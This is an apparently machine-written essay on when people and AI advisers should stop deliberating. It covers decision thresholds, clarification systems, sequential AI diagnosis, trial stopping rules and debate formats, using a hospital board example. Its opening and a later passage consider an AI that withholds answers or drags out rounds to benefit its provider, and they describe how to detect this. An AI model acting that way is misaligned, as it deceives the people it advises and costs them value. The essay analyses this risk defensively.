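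The two explanations also predict different behaviour in a serious deliberation. A provider that maximized time in the way Hébert and Zhong describe would hold back the answer. Training on approval should discourage that, because people like getting answers. It should instead produce an AI that answers promptly and then keeps offering more. The follow-up questions that Chen and Hiniker's participants described look more like a result of training on approval, but nobody in these studies checked whether an assistant was withholding anything. A board could roughly check this by asking the AI at the start for everything it would include if it could send only one message. If later rounds keep producing important facts that the AI could have given then, the board has reason to suspect that the AI was holding them back.

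## Rules for an AI that must ask, act, abstain or hand over

An AI needs a rule for deciding when the board's answer to a question is worth prolonging the conversation. If it never asks, it will sometimes act on a misunderstanding.

### Thresholds for acting and asking

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes such a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read people's email and offered to put meetings in their calendars. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help with scheduling and used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or go ahead.

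The same rule works for the hospital board's AI. Suppose the board's minutes are vague, and the AI has to work out whether the board wants it to start the protocol on the wards. Four payoffs matter:

| | The board wants it | The board doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts | 100 | −100 |
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the board wants this, acting is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) and doing nothing is worth 0. In general, acting is better than doing nothing when *p* is above

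(loss from an unwanted action) / (loss from an unwanted action + gain from a wanted one)

which is 100/200 = 0.5 here, as in the board's own choice between adopting and declining.

The AI can also ask. The board knows what it wants, so its answer settles the matter. If the question costs 4, asking is worth 100*p* − 4. That is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.04, and worse than acting when *p* is above 0.96. A more expensive question narrows the range in which the AI should ask:

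| Cost of asking | Do nothing below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising the loss from an unwanted start to 1,000 moves the upper threshold from 0.96 to 0.996 but leaves the lower one at 0.04.

Horvitz notes that payoffs change with circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, and less annoying on a large screen. LookOut let users enter their own payoffs or simply set the thresholds, but anyone who sets a threshold implicitly chooses payoffs too. A hospital that lets its AI act alone at 0.8 is treating a question as if it reduces the payoff by 20. If a question reduces it by only 4, acting at that point is worth 60 and asking is worth 76, so the AI loses 16 by acting.

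LookOut could also do less when it was uncertain. If it couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it showed the user the whole week. The board's AI could similarly draft the instructions for the wards without sending them.

### Choosing a question by what it would change

Horvitz's thresholds help decide whether to ask a given question, but not which question to ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that does both. In their question-answering tests, it works like this:

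1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. The model writes five possible questions.
3. For each question, it picks a meaning at random according to the weights, simulates the user's reply, revises the weights, and estimates how good its response would then be.
4. It subtracts a cost for the words the user would have to read and write.
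5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than responding at once.

REVOIR therefore stops asking when no question's expected improvement to the response outweighs the burden of asking it. Many other assistants ask until their uncertainty about the user's meaning falls below a threshold, which can lead to unnecessary questions. For example, if the AI doesn't know whether the board means the surgical or medical ward, but the dose is the same on both, asking would remove the uncertainty without changing the answer.

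REVOIR also takes into account that users can correct it. If the board's AI only drafts the instructions, and having to reject an unwanted draft reduces the value by 3, then at a 0.6 probability that the draft is wanted, drafting is worth 60 − 0.4 × 3 = 58.8 and asking first is worth 56, so the AI should write the draft.

On a set of ambiguous factual questions, two methods based on uncertainty gave answers about as good as REVOIR's when the assistant's first answer was final, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used one small model to test what changed when users could correct a wrong answer. With that model, the combined number of questions and corrections fell for REVOIR and rose for every other method.

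REVOIR was also tested on cooking tasks in a simulated house, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while an assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, probably because it had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it only matched the assistant that always asked, though it asked an eleventh as many questions.

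In the cooking tests, the penalty for each question was equivalent to only 0.05 percentage points of satisfied preferences, so REVOIR stopped asking because it estimated that further answers would make almost no difference. Yet it missed more than 40% of the preferences, so some of its estimates must have been wrong. It also follows a one-step rule, which can make it stop too early.

Language models played all the users in these experiments. Human checkers agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but real users may also get bored, misread the question or change their minds.

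### Too few questions and too many tests

By default, models tend to respond to an ambiguous request without asking what it means. In the factual tests, assistants that only reasoned in words before responding asked very few questions, and their answers were worse as a result. More reasoning didn't fix this. GPT-5.4-mini asked almost no questions at its higher reasoning-effort settings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request.

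A model also can't ask a question that separates two possibilities if it has identified only one. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the alternatives a doctor should consider.

With medical tests, models seem to err in the other direction. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a comparison across 200 cases, in which the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. This doesn't prove that the extra tests were needless, because some might have found something. But a model doesn't pay for tests, and unless someone tells it the prices, it has little basis for keeping costs down.

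### Diagnosis one test at a time

Medical diagnosis is the fullest test so far of whether an AI can decide when to stop gathering information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise for doctors and AI systems. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must request everything else from a language model that has the full case file. A visit costs $300, and tests cost roughly what a large American health system charged for them in 2023. The case ends when the diagnostician commits to a diagnosis.

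Here the information arrives in pieces, and weaker models often settled on a diagnosis too early. They considered fewer diagnoses, so they never ordered the tests that would have distinguished between the possibilities. OpenAI's o3 was right far more often but spent a lot of money. This may be partly because the instructions told models to ask enough questions and order enough tests, and didn't mention cost.

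Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with a probability for each. Another picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a fourth objects to expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. The fifth checks that the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis if its certainty is above a threshold.

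The panel therefore commits when it is certain enough, and cost mainly affects which tests it orders. A certainty threshold can work well, as 90% does for the hospital board, but the right threshold depends on the stakes and on the tests that remain. A panel that is 80% sure should stop if every remaining test is expensive and would not change the treatment.

In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the man if he had swallowed any hand sanitizer, and he admitted it. The panel confirmed this with a blood test and spent $795 in total.

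The averages for the 2025 version are:

| Diagnostician | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems did at least as well on those as on the rest.

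Combining several panels adds 5.6 percentage points to the budget version's accuracy and $4,788 per case to its cost, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. That could be worth paying if the missed disease is a treatable cancer, but not if the patient would get the same treatment anyway, so accuracy alone can't determine which version stops at the right time.

*Science* published the study in October 2026 with newer results and 325 additional cases from emergency admissions. MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency ones, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for general physicians, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). The physicians in the journal comparison could consult reference materials this time. Physicians without references scored 22%, as 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO'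 공개*. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the journal comparison with references to describe the tool as more than twice as accurate. Microsoft also says its system cut the estimated cost of a diagnosis to between a half and a third of what existing systems spend.

### What simulated patients leave out

None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds diseases that aren't there. This is a serious gap in a test of when to stop, because in an ordinary clinic the right decision is often to order nothing and send the patient home. The emergency cases are more typical, but those patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

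The simulation leaves out the burdens of testing, such as a week's wait for a result or the suffering a biopsy can cause. If the diagnostician orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the model with the case file generates a plausible result. That model also has access to the final diagnosis, so an invented result could give the answer away. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found eight possible problems but no leaks of the diagnosis.

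The physicians' results are also a poor guide to when doctors stop in practice. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, with no real patient at risk. They were generalists, and 박 cites TechCrunch's observation that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. It seems safe to conclude that MAI-DxO beats a lone generalist at this exercise by a wide margin. We don't yet know whether it stops testing at the right time for real patients, but a study Microsoft has begun with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston should help answer that.

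### Acting only above a lower bound

MAI-DxO applies its threshold to the panel's own estimate of its certainty. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead uses how often the system was right in similar situations, where the system is a group of language models that debate a question over several rounds.

After each round, the system reduces the debate so far to a few numbers and finds the past debates with the most similar numbers. It has a record of whether the models' answers in those debates were right. It uses that record to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is right, and acts only if the bound is above a threshold the user has chosen. If no round clears the threshold, a person decides.

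The lower bound makes the system cautious when it has little experience. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the models were right in 47 of the 50 most similar debates, or 94%. A standard 95% lower bound is then only about 0.85, so the system shouldn't act. If they had been right in 470 of 500, the bound would be about 0.92, so the system could act.

The user also declares in advance how often the system may act wrongly. That budget has to cover three risks:

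- the past cases gave a misleading bound by chance;
- the answer is wrong even though the bound is correct, since a 92% chance of being right leaves an 8% chance of error;
- the few numbers that describe a debate leave out something important, so that debates which look similar aren't.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of questions. On the sets where the system acted at all, it used 9–12% of its error budget. At best, it handled 84% of the questions itself, and 96% of the answers it acted on were right. On the sets they chose as stress tests, it handed the questions over.

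If the hospital would accept wrong actions 5% of the time and gets them about 0.5% of the time, the system is probably sending people many questions it could have handled. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary confidence threshold can do as well if someone tunes it separately for each task. But their method lets the hospital choose the error rate beforehand and check the reasoning behind it, which matters more when a decision is hard to reverse.

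### When to pay for a person

Handing over is worthwhile if the person improves the decision by more than their time costs. When the board puts the probability that the protocol works at 0.857, adopting at once is worth 71.4, and a specialist who could always tell whether it works would raise this to 85.7. The option of buying more reports is worth 73.8, so the board should pay the specialist at most 85.7 − 73.8 = 11.9, and less if the specialist can be wrong.

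Two designs from 2026 help decide what to send to a person when there are many things to check. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose SCALE, which extends Wald's sequential test. A hospital could use it to test whether 5% or 15% of its AI's patient summaries contain a serious error. For each summary, the hospital can ask a second AI, ask a doctor, or ask the second AI and then possibly a doctor. If the hospital runs out of summaries before reaching one of Wald's boundaries, it applies a final test that it chose in advance.

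Suppose the second AI flags 80% of the faulty summaries and 10% of the sound ones. A flag multiplies the odds in favour of the 15% error rate by 1.52. If a doctor then checks the summary, the multiplier rises to 3 if there is an error and falls to 0.89 if there isn't. Without a flag, the multiplier is 0.92, and a doctor would nearly always find the summary sound, which lowers the multiplier only to 0.89. The hospital should spend most of the doctor's time on the flagged summaries, because checking those usually changes the odds more.

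In Ham and colleagues' numerical examples, SCALE cost up to 39% less than relying on people alone or AI alone, whichever was cheaper. The saving is largest when doctors are neither very cheap nor very expensive. If the hospital doesn't know how often the checking AI errs, it first has to pay doctors to check a sample that the AI has also checked.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask instead which parts of a single complicated case a person should judge. Their rule favours the parts that matter most to the decision and on which a person's judgment is hardest to predict from the AI's assessment. A large disagreement between people and the AI isn't enough reason to ask a person. If the AI overstates the benefit of every protocol by the same amount, the board can subtract that amount without asking anyone. But if the AI calls the staffing adequate at every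 hospital, the board can't tell from its assessment whether this one has enough staff, and somebody should ask the head nurse.

Tan and colleagues tried the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Human judgements on three aspects, together with AI scores on all ten, predicted a paper's average rating almost as well as human judgements on all ten. However, a language model extracted the human judgements from finished reviews instead of reviewers being asked for them, which probably made the predictions look better than they would be in practice. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have been enough in this case.

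### "I don't know" as an exit

When the AI can neither answer well nor hand the question to someone who can, it can abstain. The film experiments showed that people abstain less once an AI has answered. The first formula in this section also sets how confident an AI should be before it answers. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If a developer rewards a model for right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, the threshold is zero and the best policy is to guess every time.

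An AI that is right 80% of the time might know the answer in 60% of cases and guess at even odds in the other 40%. The guessing harms the board more than it might seem, because the board can't tell which answers are guesses. It still gets a net value of 42.35 at best.

Now suppose that each AI it consults says "I don't know" instead of guessing. Every answer is then right, and the board can stop at the first one. An "I don't know" still costs 4 and leaves the board where it was, so the value *V* of asking satisfies

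*V* = −4 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × *V*

which gives *V* ≈ 53.3. The AIs know no more than before, but the board gains 11 because they admit what they don't know. As before, this assumes that each new source is independent of the last.

Abstaining too often also lowers the board's payoff, but by less than one might expect. If the AIs answered only a quarter of the time and were always right, the board would get 60 − 4/0.25 = 44, still slightly more than from AIs that always answer and are right 80% of the time. The order reverses if the deduction per round is large. At 12 per round, AIs that always answer are worth 28 to the board, while waiting for an answer from AIs that give one a quarter of the time is worth 12. With the second kind, the board would do better to adopt at once, which is worth 20.

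An AI that abstains should also explain why, so that the board doesn't have to work out for itself whether anyone could answer. If the AI says that the trials disagree, the board might pay for another trial. If it says that it has no data on children, the board might ask a paediatrician.

### Probabilities, prices and past cases

All these rules need calibrated probabilities, meaning that things the AI calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. REVOIR gets its probabilities by asking a language model to score how well each interpretation fits, and MAI-DxO gets them from a model playing a doctor. Neither step guarantees calibration. An AI can also be calibrated in one place and badly wrong in another. Suppose it learned from protocols of which 60% worked, and now advises a hospital where only 10% do. After two favourable reports it will say 0.96, but the correct probability is

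(0.1 × 16) / (0.1 × 16 + 0.9) = 0.64

Adopting is then worth 28 to the board, and not the 92 it expects. The AI would commit when it should have asked again.

The rules also need a penalty for each question, test or hour of a specialist's time. Researchers usually base it on something they can count. REVOIR applies no penalty to a question under 100 words, and Nori and colleagues use dollar cost as a proxy for other burdens, including pain and delay. A hospital can do better by setting different penalties for interruptions at different times of day, since the same question may be welcome in a planning meeting and dangerous during surgery.

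Past cases are the hardest of these to supply. Wang and colleagues offer checks that can reveal when their assumptions fail, but a new case can still differ from the old ones in a way that nobody recorded. If the board is considering the first protocol of its kind, the system may have no similar cases. A well-built system will then hand the question back to the board instead of acting, which avoids a mistake but leaves the board no closer to knowing whether to adopt the protocol.

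## Who ends the deliberation, and rules fixed in advance

Even if the hospital board has a good stopping rule, somebody has to apply it. The board can end the deliberation itself, or leave that to the AI, a third party or a deadline. Each choice prevents some errors and makes others more likely:

| Who ends it | Guards against | Invites |
|---|---|---|
| The board | An adviser that stops or continues for its own benefit | Accepting a persuasive answer too soon |
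| The AI | Impatience and miscounted evidence | Stopping or continuing to suit its provider |
| A third party | An eager board and an interested adviser | Too much caution, if people blame it only for harm |
| A deadline | Inquiry without end | Haste, and deadlines that somebody has invented |

The board has the strongest claim, because it answers for the result. But people who hold the right to stop often use it as soon as an answer looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI cited a source that seemed to support its answer, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time instead of 92%. On these figures, a citation helps if the AI is right in more than about 57% of the disagreements in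 which one side is right. (The physicians judged for themselves which sources were supportive, so some may simply have been kinder to sources for answers they already believed.)

An AI doesn't get bored, and it can count reports correctly, but its provider's incentives can deprive the board of most of what it would gain from the truth (see "When the adviser gains from an early end").

A third party can have skewed incentives too. Suppose a safety committee decides when the board may adopt, and people will blame the committee for harmful protocols but not for delay. If it treats a harm as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, it waits for a lead of four favourable reports. It then lets through only 0.4% of harmful protocols, compared with 5.9% under the board's best rule. But net value, measured by the board's payoffs, falls from 42.35 to 36.3.

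A deadline that leaves time for five reports limits indecision and hardly lowers the board's net value. It protects the board less against a provider that profits from every round, because the provider can fill all five rounds and reveal the truth at the end only half the time. The rounds then lower the board's value by 20 and the even chance of the truth raises it by 20, so the board is no better off than if it had adopted at once.

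The right to stop can also be divided, for example by letting any member insist on one more report before the board adopts. Using this right at a probability of 0.96 loses about 3.5, while using it at 0.6 gains 16. The board would lose overall only if members misused the right about five times or more for each hasty adoption they prevented, so it seems a good right to grant.

### What clinical trials settle before they start

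Medical researchers have faced these problems for decades. A trial may run for years, and if the treatment works very well or does harm, it would be wrong to keep giving half the patients the worse option. So researchers look at the results during the trial, but they decide beforehand when to look and what would make them stop.

The usual test counts a result as significant if a useless treatment would produce one that extreme less than 5% of the time. That false alarm rate holds only if researchers look at the data once. With five evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, and with ten, to about 19%. Five independent looks would give 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but these looks overlap because each includes the earlier patients. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives 19% for five looks, which seems to be a slip.) Simulations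 in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* also found that false alarms increased, to above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. Klim McPherson warned doctors about this in a short note in 1974, which *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits with lasting influence on trial design.

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists the thresholds for five looks under three common rules. A trial stops for benefit if its p-value, the probability of so extreme a result from a useless treatment, is below the threshold:

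| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but under it a trial that runs to the end with a p-value of 0.03 fails. O'Brien and Fleming's rule almost forbids stopping at the first look and leaves the last threshold close to the usual 5%. The strict early threshold makes sense because, as *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* points out, early results come from few patients and fluctuate. In the A/B testing simulations, adding one interim look under this rule raised the maximum sample only slightly, from 500 per group to between 502 and 519.

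The thresholds depend on the number of looks. With three looks instead of five, Pocock's threshold is 0.0221, according to *Sequential Analysis*. A researcher who adds a look halfway through has therefore used the wrong threshold for the earlier looks.

Trials can also set different standards for stopping for benefit and stopping for harm. One protocol for testing chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, schedules interim analyses after 25%, 50% and 75% of the data are in. To stop for benefit, the difference between the groups must reach 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 standard errors respectively. About 2.37 is enough to stop for harm at any of the three, so at the first two analyses the trial can stop for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop for benefit.

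The people running a trial usually don't see the interim results. In the protocol for a British cancer trial, *Frailty-adjusted therapy in Transplant Non-Eligible patients with newly diagnosed Multiple Myeloma*, an independent committee reviews these results in confidence about once a year and recommends to a separate steering committee whether to continue. This prevents the people who most want the treatment to succeed from stopping the trial when the results look good by chance.

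### Asking until the AI says yes

A board that starts from a sound prior and uses Bayes' rule to update on every report doesn't need Pocock's corrections. It can check the evidence after each report and stop when one side leads by two. But people who talk to an AI rarely do this. They rephrase the question, open a new conversation, or try another model, and they remember the answer they were hoping for.

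Suppose the chief physician wants the protocol and will ask up to five times, stopping at the first favourable report and showing the board only that one. Even if the errors are independent, a harmful protocol gets a favourable report with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A working protocol almost always gets one. The physician buys 2.1 reports on average. Although every report the board sees is genuine, the board's net value is 24.7, less than the 36 it would have had from buying one report and following it.

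Keeping a full record is probably the most useful practice to borrow from trials. Before the first question, the board can write down what it will ask, which sources count as independent, the maximum number of reports it will buy, and what result would make it decline. Someone with no stake in the protocol should see every attempt, including the abandoned ones. Hiding interim results from the board makes less sense, because the board has to think about the reports, not just count them.

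Strict early boundaries also make sense for the board when it doubts its prior. If only 10% of such protocols work, rather than the 60% the board assumes, a third favourable report raises the correct probability that the protocol works from 0.64 to 0.88. A board that has never judged this kind of protocol has good reason to ask for the third report, even though by its own calculation it should stop.

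### Making people pause

Written rules don't help much if people click "accept" without thinking, so designers have tried interfaces that force a pause. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that these interfaces reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It also notes that nobody seems to have tested forcing measures against manipulative tactics in long AI conversations, where a deliberating board would need them most.

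In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before accepting the work, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often, significantly less than the "what if" group but not significantly less than the group without prompts. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group without prompts. It would be premature to base a hospital's safeguards on these results. Participants also found the "what if" questions more helpful, so asking users which safeguard works is a poor way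 to choose one.

Another possible rule is to require doctors to form an opinion before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI working alone.

### Arguing with the AI about each reason

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, tried something more ambitious than a pause. Their participants predicted whether applicants would get into an American graduate programme. One group deliberated with an AI like this:

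1. The participant rates how much each part of the application, such as grades or recommendation letters, helps or hurts.
2. The AI shows its own ratings, picks the biggest disagreement and asks for reasons.
3. The participant defends the rating or challenges the AI's, and the AI responds with patterns from its data.
4. The participant changes the rating, keeps it or argues further, then chooses whether to discuss another part.
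5. The AI asks for a final check, and the participant decides.

The participant therefore holds the right to stop, but has to pass several points at which continuing is easy.

Of the 153 participants, 48 deliberated, 51 made a prediction and then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and 54 worked alone. The deliberation group was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the explanation group. It followed 47% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 65% for the explanation group, and didn't reject significantly more of the right ones. The deliberation and explanation groups both committed to a prediction first, so that step can't explain the difference. However, the deliberation group was not significantly more accurate than the people who worked without AI.

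Deliberation also took much longer. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives median times per decision of 236 seconds with deliberation, 33 with an explanation and 23 alone. For a board deciding about a protocol, three extra minutes are negligible. If the 7.4-point gain in accuracy carried over to a report that the board bought and followed, the gain would be worth 7.4, nearly twice the price of a whole round.

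These findings may not carry over, because Ma and colleagues deliberately chose four borderline applicants on whom people and the AI tended to disagree, and the AI was right only half the time. Distrusting such an AI is bound to help. If people kept accepting and rejecting its advice at the same rates, the plain explanation would do better once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. That figure is rough because it depends on a small difference in how often people rejected good advice. Many current systems might well be above it.

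The AI also changed its own ratings during the argument, using this formula:

new rating = ((1 − *U*) × AI's rating + *S* × participant's rating) / (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the participant's argument, as scored by a language model, both between 0 and 1. With *U* at 0.2 and *S* at 0.8, the AI moves halfway to the participant's view. This shift isn't based on new information about the applicant, so a board should not count the resulting agreement as another favourable report. Eleven of the 48 participants thought the AI adjusted its views too often.

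### Ten minutes or thirty

How much time people have changes when they should bring in the AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a civic decision and asked them to write an essay defending a choice. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use an AI that had the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. The average essay scores were:

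| AI available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, starting with the AI was clearly better than getting it at the end. With 30 minutes, getting it at the end was better, though no two of the 30-minute groups differed significantly when compared directly. The extra 20 minutes added 3 to 4 points for people who began alone and much less for people who began with the AI. Those who began with it seem to have stopped developing their own view early. People who got the AI late made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided.

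The scores mostly reflect how many valid arguments people made, not whether they chose well, but they still suggest a sensible default. A board with a real deadline in minutes should ask the AI at once. If it has an afternoon, it should read the trials and write down its view before asking the AI.

Some organisations face a different kind of time pressure because they have to make a great many short decisions. Making 1,000 decisions takes a person about 66 hours at 236 seconds each, and about 9 hours at 33 seconds each. Anyone who uses AI to produce recommendations faster must either hire more reviewers or spend less time on each review.

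Military targeting is the gravest example, because nobody can reverse a strike. We can't tell how carefully a force checked its targets from the number it hits in a day alone, since many people can work in parallel and planners may have examined some targets months before. To judge the review, we would need to know how long each reviewer had, what they saw besides the AI's recommendation, how old the intelligence was, and how often they said no.

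The law sets no minimum time for deliberation. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. A force that generates targets faster than its staff can check them might argue that a longer check wasn't feasible, but that argument is weak if the force could have slowed down. The protocol sets a firmer rule for when time runs out. If there is doubt about whether a military force is using a building such as a school, attackers must presume that it is not. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, but it also sets no minimum time, and it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

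### Fixed rounds and open debates

A group can also set the number of rounds in advance. In the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested in 2024, members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. Language models draft statements meant to express common ground, the members rank them and criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. The process took about 15 minutes and ended after one round of criticism, whether or not everyone agreed.

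A fixed end keeps the most stubborn member from winning by outlasting the others. In the experiment, the revised statements were more popular than the first ones, and groups finished less divided than they began. But popularity is the wrong measure for the hospital board, which could unite behind a harmful protocol. The results also can't show that two rounds is the right number.

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, combined a limit on rounds with a forced decision. Four AI agents with different roles propose, challenge and score options, but they cannot add new ones in the last round. If no option is clearly ahead by then, fixed tie-breaking rules choose one, which happened in 51% of sessions. An AI judge gave the results an average of 8.24 out of 10, compared with 7.75 for an unstructured debate and 8.84 for a single agent that used about a sixtieth of the computation. The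 structure helped most when each agent's perspective covered only part of the information (9.56, against 9.25 for the single agent). It did much worse on routine decisions, scoring 5.39 against 7.88. A board should therefore use such a procedure only for questions on which its members know different things.

In an adversarial debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a human judge may decide when to end it. The judge's main risk is stopping before the reply. Suppose the judge starts with a 0.6 probability that a protocol works. One AI can always find a good argument for the protocol, while its opponent finds a sound rebuttal 80% of the time if the protocol is harmful and 20% of the time if it works. A judge who stops after the opening argument has learned nothing from it, so the probability stays at 0.6, and adopting the protocol is right 60% of the time. A judge who waits for the reply is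 right 80% of the time. So even a judge who is free to stop should do so only after both sides have answered.

### Writing down what would reopen the question

Each of Prakash's sessions ended with a record of the chosen option, the remaining objections and the conditions for reconsidering the choice. Nobody tested whether those conditions were any good. The board can work out its own conditions, at least roughly.

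Suppose it has adopted at 0.96, can still withdraw the protocol, and has nearly all of the benefit or harm still ahead. If it reopens the question and follows its best rule from there, it gains or loses the following:

| What has happened since | Probability now | Gain from reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but a member asks again | 0.96 | −3.5 |
| The two reports turn out to be one | 0.857 | 2.4 |
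| One unfavourable report | 0.857 | 2.4 |
| Two unfavourable reports | 0.6 | 22.4 |

Reopening also takes meetings and unsettles the nurses. If that costs another 10, one unfavourable report isn't enough and two are.

A change in the stakes can justify buying another report, even without new evidence. At 0.96, one becomes worth buying once the loss from harm exceeds about 244, or about 577 if reopening costs 10. The board should also buy a third report if the price fell from 4 to 1, provided that reopening cost nothing extra.

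These figures will be wrong in detail for any real hospital, but it is still worth choosing some thresholds beforehand, because people who have adopted a protocol tend to find reasons to keep it. A hospital that took up tight glucose control in 2005 could have promised to suspend it if a larger trial in several hospitals found more deaths, a condition NICE-SUGAR would have met in 2009. As in the chloroquine trial, the clause can require less evidence to suspend a treatment than to start one. The board should also let someone outside it, such as the head of ward monitoring, invoke the clause without its permission.

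A binding clause can even justify ending deliberation sooner. In the earlier example of a report due in a year, adopting the protocol at once was better than waiting only if the board was at least 89% likely to withdraw it after an unfavourable report. Few boards could honestly promise that from good intentions alone, but a board might be able to if its approval lapsed automatically after such a report.
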